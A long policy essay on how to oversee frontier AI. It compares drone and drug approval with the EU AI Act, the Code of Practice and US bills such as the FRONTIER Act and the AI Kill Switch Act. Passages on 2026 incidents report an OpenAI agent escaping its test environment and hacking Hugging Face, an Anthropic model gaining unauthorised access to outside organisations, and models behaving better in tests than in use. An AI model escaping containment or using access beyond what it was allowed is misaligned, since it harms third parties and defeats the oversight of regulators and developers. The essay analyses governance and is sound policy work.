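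Most drone accidents would do small, local harm, although the inspector general warned in 2016 that nobody yet knew what a small drone would do to a jet engine. The FAA could also limit the damage without understanding every design. A drone that fails over a closed film set, far from the public, is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the crew. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to give only selected users access, but that protection ends when the developer releases the model to the public.

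Copying an approval also requires similar applicants. The FAA could sort most of its applications into two groups and compare simple facts such as weight and altitude. There are few frontier AI developers, and two models with similar descriptions may differ in their ability to find software flaws. An AI regulator could safely reuse an earlier application's format and list of tests, but it would need new results for each model.

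A drone crash is usually obvious at once, but harm from a misused model may appear months later and be hard to trace. An AI regulator would therefore have to learn from slower feedback than the FAA had, and the FAA made poor use of its feedback.

Film companies had little reason to keep farmers or surveyors from flying drones, but frontier AI developers compete for many of the same customers. The first AI developer to win approval would therefore have more to gain than the film companies did from terms its rivals found hard to meet.

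## The European Union's choice to write general obligations first

The FAA approved thousands of individual drone operators before it had a general rule, whereas the European Union wrote general rules for AI first. Its AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a highly capable model in the EU, but no company needs permission to release one. Because the duties are broad, the European Commission, the EU's executive, still has to judge each company's safety measures individually.

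### What the Act requires

The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission explains that this risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

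A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The 2026 US framework, by contrast, reportedly exempts open models from review.

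The threshold is a rule, but most of the duties are standards. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but doesn't set a limit on how much may remain. This is close to the starting point Schuett and colleagues recommend.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework explaining how it will identify and control risks and how much risk it will accept. The company has to cover four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It must also look for others. It then reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

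The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the compute threshold has aged

The Act's training-compute threshold is its best test of the claim that early rules do not last. It was roughly half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Developers now use far more computation to train their largest models, and they need far less than before to reach any given level of ability.

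The table shows what happens if, each year, the largest training run quadruples and the computation needed to match the 2023 model falls by two-thirds. Both rates are close to estimates that the research group Epoch AI published in 2024.

| Year | Largest training run (operations) | Needed to match the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
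| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²³ |

*(Illustrative projection, not measurements.)*

On these assumptions, the threshold in 2026 covers some models trained with less than a hundredth of the leading model's compute. It also misses new models that can do everything the 2023 leader could. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold, so the presumption no longer applied to only a few frontier models.

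A model close to the frontier can also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and used 37 billion parameters to process each one. A common approximation of training compute multiplies these two numbers together and then by six, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests.

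Training methods have changed too. The Act's preamble covers some of these changes by counting computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. But models such as o1 and R1 also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, and the threshold doesn't count that computation.

The Act lets the Commission correct these errors. The Commission must revise the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. Yet the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has the original number.

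The other corrections work one model at a time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that its capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission rules on each such argument under Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). It therefore has to make more individual decisions as the threshold becomes a less accurate measure of real capabilities.

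The threshold therefore remains law but has become less accurate. This is tolerable while it only determines which companies must assess their models, because a company included by mistake faces extra work and can ask for an exemption. It would do much more harm as a condition for release. The threshold also depends on honest reporting. In November 2026, three research and advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their computation and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

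### Which parts were late

Lawmakers postponed a different part of the Act, its detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The same package of amendments bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people who have not consented.

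The Code was also late. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that it was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect. That left companies little time to adapt, so the AI Office promised not to penalise signatories that had not fully implemented the Code in the first year.

This supports part of the argument from ignorance, since the EU struggled most where it had to supply technical detail. But the general duties for models started on schedule. The EU did not need case-by-case approval to cover the period before it could write that detail.

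### Who wrote the Code

According to the Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and companies contributed evidence. It reports three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office chose the experts partly for their lack of financial interests.

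Model developers nevertheless had better access than most participants. The European Commission invited them to special workshops with the chairs at every stage, in addition to the general meetings. Extra workshops for civil society were still only planned in March 2025, when the last round began, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The following month Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that privileged access had helped large technology companies weaken the Code.

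The extra meetings had a practical purpose, since developers knew most about their models and would have to carry out the measures. But the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, went further, calling the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in Innovation News Network's *EU finalises General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ahead of AI Act rollout*.

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final Code, but this is weak evidence that the Code became less strict, since the drafters could merge commitments without weakening them. A more important change came in the third draft, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every company had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this narrowed what they had agreed.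 When the final Code came out, the co-chairs of a parliamentary working group still urged everyone involved to resist efforts to weaken it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

One provision of the final safety chapter favours established developers. A company need not use outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", for example one that has already gone through the full assessment. The company must know the reference model well, and it is presumed to if it built that model. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own to cite. The provision resembles the FDA's 510(k) route but protects better against drift, because the new model may not score noticeably higher than the reference model on tests of relevant capabilities.

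The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not listed either. Meta's refusal suggests the Code did not give every large developer what it wanted, but most of the leading US developers evidently found it acceptable.

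The European Commission expects companies that do not sign the Code to explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Terms that the signatories helped shape have thus become the standard for companies that refused them. Critics of case-by-case approval fear a similar effect from precedent.

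The largest companies still influenced the EU's general requirements, but writing requirements this way let rivals and critics read three drafts of the Code and object before it was final. Outsiders have not yet seen the US framework.

### Judging one company at a time

The AI Office has to decide whether each company's framework is good enough. For instance, some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with a more capable model if competitors are already releasing potentially unsafe ones. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*), but someone still has to decide which circumstances are exceptional.

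The Commission can also use its powers on individual companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can first demand information, then test the model itself or through independent experts, and finally order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

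The European Commission can sometimes act faster. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can keep a model off the market as an interim measure if it finds an apparent breach of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. A company can release its model unless the Commission objects, so this is not approval regulation, but it gives the Commission something close to a veto in an emergency. The regulation gives companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but sets no such period for an interim order.

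The AI Office has few people to exercise these powers. It had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The safety questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said some developers did not receive the request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. That is a plausible reason for treating companies differently,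 but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what those companies had told the Commission in private.

The first hard cases for the AI Act are two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

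Critics expect gaps like this in early rules. Lawmakers wrote the exemption before a model had broken out of a test. But requiring approval before release has the same weakness, because a model can do damage during testing, before its developer applies for approval.

In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. By early December there were no reports that it had fined a developer or ordered a model off the market under these powers.

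### Whether these judgements could become precedent

A later developer can read the Code but may not be able to find out what the AI Office accepted from other developers. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, the 2026 regulation requires it to close the case with a formal decision, but no article requires it to publish that decision. One article lets the Commission ask companies to mark business secrets in its decisions, which suggests that it expects to release some decisions. By contrast, EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, require the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions.

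Many cases may end in a settlement. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that no further action is needed. Other developers would probably copy these commitments if they became public, as companies did with the FTC's privacy settlements. Otherwise, only the company and the AI Office would know which measures had been accepted.

Inaction can set expectations too. Before enforcement began, Christoph warned that gaps in how companies follow the Code could become accepted practice unless the AI Office looked for them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

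A company that disagrees can at least go to court. Article 101, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Court's judgments would be public and would bind the Commission in later cases, but the Court won't rule on disputes that companies settle.

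## Proposed approval systems for frontier AI and their safeguards

The EU's AI Office can question a developer about a model without declaring the model safe. A regulator that approves models must decide on each one, so it faces Justice Jackson's objection in *Chenery II* that officials who know too little to write a rule may also know too little to judge a case.

### What made approval work for drugs

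Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the conditions that let drug approval work and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet. A drug regulator can define the product because a drug is a particular molecule. But developers and their customers keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to other software, and each change can alter the risk. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes create a new model that needs its own approval. It would also have more difficulty combining evidence, because thousands of patients take the same drug, while a finding about one AI model may not apply to the next.

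Drug regulators can measure most of a drug's risk. They know to look for liver damage, for instance, and can estimate how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms and probabilities for frontier AI. Testers often use red-teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour, but they can only try what they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

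Officials also need to see the test results. A company cannot legally try a new drug on people in the United States without telling the FDA, whereas an AI developer can test a model privately and has reasons to withhold the results. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their studies after approval. Within five years, companies had completed 31 percent of the follow-up studies they promised for drugs approved in 2008. The EU's AI Office also has far fewer staff than US bank regulators, with 145 people compared with more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

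Finally, the regulator has to catch companies that skip the process. Large training runs need large data centres, which officials may be able to detect, but falling costs could let smaller or foreign developers avoid them. An unreleased model is also more dangerous than an abandoned drug because someone can steal and use it, so approval might have to begin before training. Incidents in 2026 support starting that early. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached US and Australian government websites without authorisation, one of several breaches during testing that AI companies disclosed that month.

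Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. From 1906 the US government could remove dangerous drugs from the market, but it did not review new drugs before sale until the 1930s or require proof that they worked until 1962. AI regulators might likewise start with registration and reporting, and add a veto once testing improves. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that under this plan the worst harm may happen while the regulator is still learning.

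### When judging one model is easier than writing a rule

Supporters of case-by-case approval can reply that a decision about one documented model requires less knowledge than a general rule. Someone writing a rule has to anticipate models that do not exist yet. Someone reviewing a single model can ask its developer for more evidence or limit who gets access. If the model cannot write working attack code even after testers remove its safeguards, the reviewer can dismiss that risk without knowing how much hacking ability would be too much. The FAA made a similar judgement when it let Astraeus fly drones on closed film sets before it knew how safe drones were in general.

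The reply fails if no available test can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Suppose a share *p* of models is dangerous. The review catches a share *s* of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the safe ones. If *H* is the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *C* is the cost of refusing a safe one, the veto does more good than harm when

*psH* > (1 − *p*)*fC*.

In an invented example, 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. The table compares a fairly good review with one that is no better than tossing a coin.

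| | Catches 80 percent, wrongly refuses 20 percent | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models refused | 8 | 5 |
| Dangerous models approved | 2 | 5 |
| Safe models refused | 18 | 45 |
| Dangerous share of approved models | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| The veto is worth having if *H* is more than | 2.25 times *C* | 9 times *C* |

Models approved by the coin toss are as dangerous as they would have been without any review. The coin toss is also never the best policy. If *H* is more than nine times *C*, refusing all 100 models would do even more good, and if it is less, the regulator should refuse none. So officials who cannot judge models at all can argue for a moratorium if they fear a catastrophe, or for open release if they don't, but not for case-by-case approval. That makes sense only if they know enough to sort models better than chance.

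The reply also fails if officials cannot check the developer's evidence, or if the model changes so much after approval that the evidence no longer applies. When the evidence is weak, the result depends largely on who has the burden of proof, and proposals for overseeing frontier AI differ sharply on who that should be.

### Six ways to oversee frontier AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full approval system. Congress has several weaker proposals before it, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Other designs would regulate companies instead of individual models, or let courts decide after someone has been hurt.

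| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | What binds later developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | A regulator, before training and again before release | Experiments that the developer plans and the regulator verifies | A new list of requirements for each model |
| Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department runs the tests | Results of compulsory testing | The duty to take part |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, and the commerce secretary in an emergency | Company records and outside assessments | Federal regulations and the verifiers' approved methods |
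| Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | Signs that a system can cause catastrophic harm | The duty to be able to shut a system down |
| Company-based oversight | A regulator or auditors | How the company manages risk across all its work | General duties for every company above a certain size |
| Liability | Judges and juries | Documents and testimony that each side can demand | Published appeal rulings |

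### Certification before training

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a high compute threshold. It would have to describe the model, its timetable, the abilities it expected the model to gain and its security measures. While the model trained under supervision, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would specify where the developer could deploy the model and what it had to monitor afterwards.

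Under this timetable, a developer would learn the requirements before it had spent all its money. The regulator could also stop a project before training, which partly answers Justice Douglas's objection that money already spent favours the applicant. But the scheme needs a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them, and *Certified Safe* lists both among its five main challenges.

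The FAA has an easier task than an AI regulator would, because it starts from detailed airworthiness standards and writes special conditions only where an aircraft has a novel feature those standards do not cover. An AI regulator would at first have to rely almost entirely on special conditions. The aviation example therefore supports combining rules with individual decisions more than it supports starting without rules.

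*Certified Safe* also cites the very low number of deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it first approved in 1967, and had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Neither crash proves that certification does more harm than good, but the MAX's approval shared a weakness with the chain of clearances that brought the metal hips to patients, because both relied on approvals of earlier designs.

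### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government its own evidence, which was mostly missing from the public record of the 2026 reviews, but 90 days is very little time to build a laboratory that can find the dangers. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

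The most detailed bill from 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but anyone who trained one with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

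For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, the bill adds an "independent verification organisation", a private body that the government licenses. This organisation could see the company's unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

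Weighing benefits against risks is a very open-ended standard. The verifiers, which are the organisations that check models, would supply most of the detail, because each would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would then decide whether those tests and methods were adequate. The bill thus replaces case-by-case approval of models with case-by-case approval of verifiers.

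Similar models could still get different treatment if their verifiers used different tests, and developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient verifier. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had checked turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This is a useful way to stop early methods from lasting too long, but it depends on the under secretary noticing that they are obsolete.

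The closest thing to a veto is an emergency order. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a final one, and would have to give the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After the hearing, the developer could go to court.

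These protections would address most of Anthropic's complaints about the June order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But that clause might not have prevented the June order, because the Commerce Department could justify a similar order by citing foreign access to sensitive technology instead.

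Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of that compute, so a later developer could build a similarly efficient model that is dangerous but outside the law.

The bill does not count information as new help to an attacker if people could already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore apparently could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, although it could under the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted. However, another clause refers only to help that is "not publicly available", which a developer could read as allowing that excuse.

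The bill has practical gaps. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office that would have to write all these regulations is created by a single line in the definitions. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. ARI also helped lead the September letter about the secret framework. However, *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the cut in the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours.

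Developers try to shape legislation as well as individual approvals. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in early June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Obernolte and Trahan had their own draft at the time. General legislation therefore does not remove the risk of capture, but anyone can compare OpenAI's blueprint with the bill.

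The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), officials would then check that the developer had complied and report to Congress. Officials would not have to judge a model before its release, but this approach would not work for open models.

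All of these bills face obstacles in Congress. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing for a vote in September, but Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects more congressional scrutiny of AI companies after the Democrats' gains in November.

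Senate negotiators have also discussed giving the government something closer to a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. People who otherwise want federal legislation disagree about overriding state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a response to a separate proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that states must remain free to go further, and that government rather than AI companies should set the standards.

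### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. A company would have special duties based on features such as its spending on AI research, regardless of how much computation went into any one model. A regulator could then examine how the company trains, secures and uses all its systems, including those it never releases.

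This would avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, cover accidents during testing, and require fewer decisions, since a few companies produce many models. The main drawback is that the trigger may miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. A trigger can also miss a large company, as in the FRONTIER Act. The Act's two upper tiers require high revenue as well as high spending, so a laboratory that spent billions of dollars of investors' money but had no product to sell would fall into neither.

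Companies have already accepted a voluntary version. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to Lau and colleagues, it commits participants to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Voluntary cooperation has its own legal risks. After several AI leaders backed a slowdown in development that month, four subscribers sued the leaders' companies, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors. WilmerHale advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

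### Leaving the decision to courts

Liability is also a form of case-by-case learning, and it does not require anyone to predict which models are dangerous. If a model hurts someone, a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, and other developers learn from the result. Both sides can demand documents and question witnesses, so the court may see evidence that a company would not volunteer to a regulator.

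Courts can also reject an industry's standard practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners provided radios. A regulator that relied on the industry's best practices might have reached the opposite result.

Liability can address harms that approval fails to prevent, as it did with the metal hips. DePuy's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims over the ASR. Patients could sue because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally does not block such claims. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled that the FDA's stricter premarket approval blocks most of them. A strict approval system for AI could therefore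 weaken liability unless Congress preserved the right to sue. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, probably including ordinary negligence law.

The threat of damages would deter AI developers too little, because no company could pay for the worst harms that people fear from frontier AI. Victims may also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker. Even when they can, a ruling may take years, and other developers learn very little from a private settlement. Courts can sometimes act earlier, and Florida has asked one to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. But a judge deciding that request needs much the same knowledge as a regulator and has no technical staff.

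Carpenter and Ezell note that medicine already uses both approval and liability. Liability seems best suited to frequent, limited harms, while the case for approval is strongest where the damage would be too large to compensate.

### Legal limits on a US licensing system

An agency would need a statute before it could require approval for every frontier model. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Requiring developers to get permission before releasing a major technology would almost certainly be such a decision. The statute would also have to set a standard for approval, as the 1935 Act at issue in *Chenery II* did.

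Developers could argue that a licence requirement violates their right to free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not require a licence to export encryption source code under its existing rules. The full court cancelled that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its controls before the court decided. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

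The argument extends less clearly to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads as a message. A limit on a model's hacking ability would be much easier to defend than a limit on its political answers. Congress could reduce the risk by following *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt court ruling. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have similar protections. *Certified Safe* puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would be hard to sustain if courts treated releasing a model as speech.

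The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away property. A company with a model already on sale has a stronger claim to this protection than one applying for a first licence. But officials can act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

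Courts have also limited private companies' power to bind their rivals. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set wages and hours for their competitors. An AI regulator could still adopt a standard that a developer drafted, but it would have to make the decision itself.

### Safeguards and what they cost

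Publishing the reasons for each decision is the most direct protection against inconsistent decisions. The FAA published its drone exemptions and their conditions, while applicants' operating manuals could remain confidential. An AI regulator could publish its criteria, decisions and reasons but withhold the details of dangerous tests. Writing reasons takes time, and some attackers or competitors will learn something from them. An emergency order could take effect immediately, with a public explanation a week or two later. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions sending emergency orders to Congress but does not mention a duty to publish them.

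Letting outsiders challenge an application helps guard against regulatory capture, because the applicant and the agency may both want a quick approval. Congress required public hearings on reactor licences for that reason, and NIH let the public watch experts question gene therapy researchers. But the hearing on emergency reactor cooling took longer than many AI models stay current. An AI regulator could set a short deadline for deciding whether to hold a public discussion, as NIH did, and have a small panel of outside experts with security clearances review the secret evidence. Competitors should be able to submit evidence, but only the panel should be able to extend the review, because competitors would have a reason to delay a rival.

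For outside scrutiny, the FRONTIER Act relies on auditors and verifiers hired by the companies they examine. The act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. California has started to build a similar profession with a law on certifying independent evaluators, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. A regulator could better protect verifiers' independence by choosing the verifier itself and billing the developer, but it would need more staff.

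Approvals that expire prevent a product from staying approved indefinitely on old evidence. Astraeus's drone exemption, for example, lasted two years. An AI approval might need to be shorter, since attackers find new ways around safeguards and developers learn to get more from existing models. Expiry also creates repeated work for the agency and uncertainty for customers who have built products on a model, and it does little for open models. The time limits in the FRONTIER Act instead end government restrictions, which protects developers from officials who neglect to lift an order.

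An agency can also declare that its early decisions set no precedent. The US Internal Revenue Service answers individual taxpayers' questions about how the law applies to them and publishes the answers without names. By law, nobody else may cite them as precedent. Tax advisers still read them for clues, and staff can easily treat an earlier decision as settling the matter, as the Labor Board official did in *Wyman-Gordon*. An AI regulator would therefore need to tell its reviewers to consider any alternative a later applicant proposed. This would make reviews longer and their results harder to predict. It would also conflict with equal treatment unless the regulator explained why similar models got different terms.

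A deadline for writing rules limits how long an agency can rely on individual decisions. The FAA missed the deadline Congress set for small drones, and NIH ended its gene therapy reviews without writing a general rule. The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for three sets of regulations. Because those regulations would need to go through public comment, the new office would have to write them before it had learned much from the companies it oversaw. It would at least have to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year.

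Deadlines work better when missing them has consequences. In 1984 Congress banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by certain dates. The agency finished the last major set as the final deadline arrived in May 1990. For AI, Congress could let an agency's power to refuse models lapse if the agency has not issued a rule within, say, three years. Developers might then try to delay the rule, so it would be safer to let the agency keep that power after the deadline, but only for models above a fixed level of measured capability. Under either version, the agency could write the rule too hastily.

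Small developers need access to the process as well as relief from its costs. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first premarket approval application, and the FAA let small drone operators copy earlier applications. An AI regulator could publish a model application, offer every applicant the same advice meetings and make its test facilities available at low cost. It could also publish the general advice it gave in those meetings, so that large companies would not learn more just by asking more often. These measures would take staff time from reviews and reveal a little about earlier applicants' methods.

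Exempting small companies is cheaper, and the FRONTIER Act exempts them from most of its duties. But an exempt developer gets no practice at satisfying the regulator until it grows large enough to lose the exemption. The bill would give a newly "large" developer as little as 90 days to publish its safety framework and hire an auditor, while its established rivals would already have been through the process several times.
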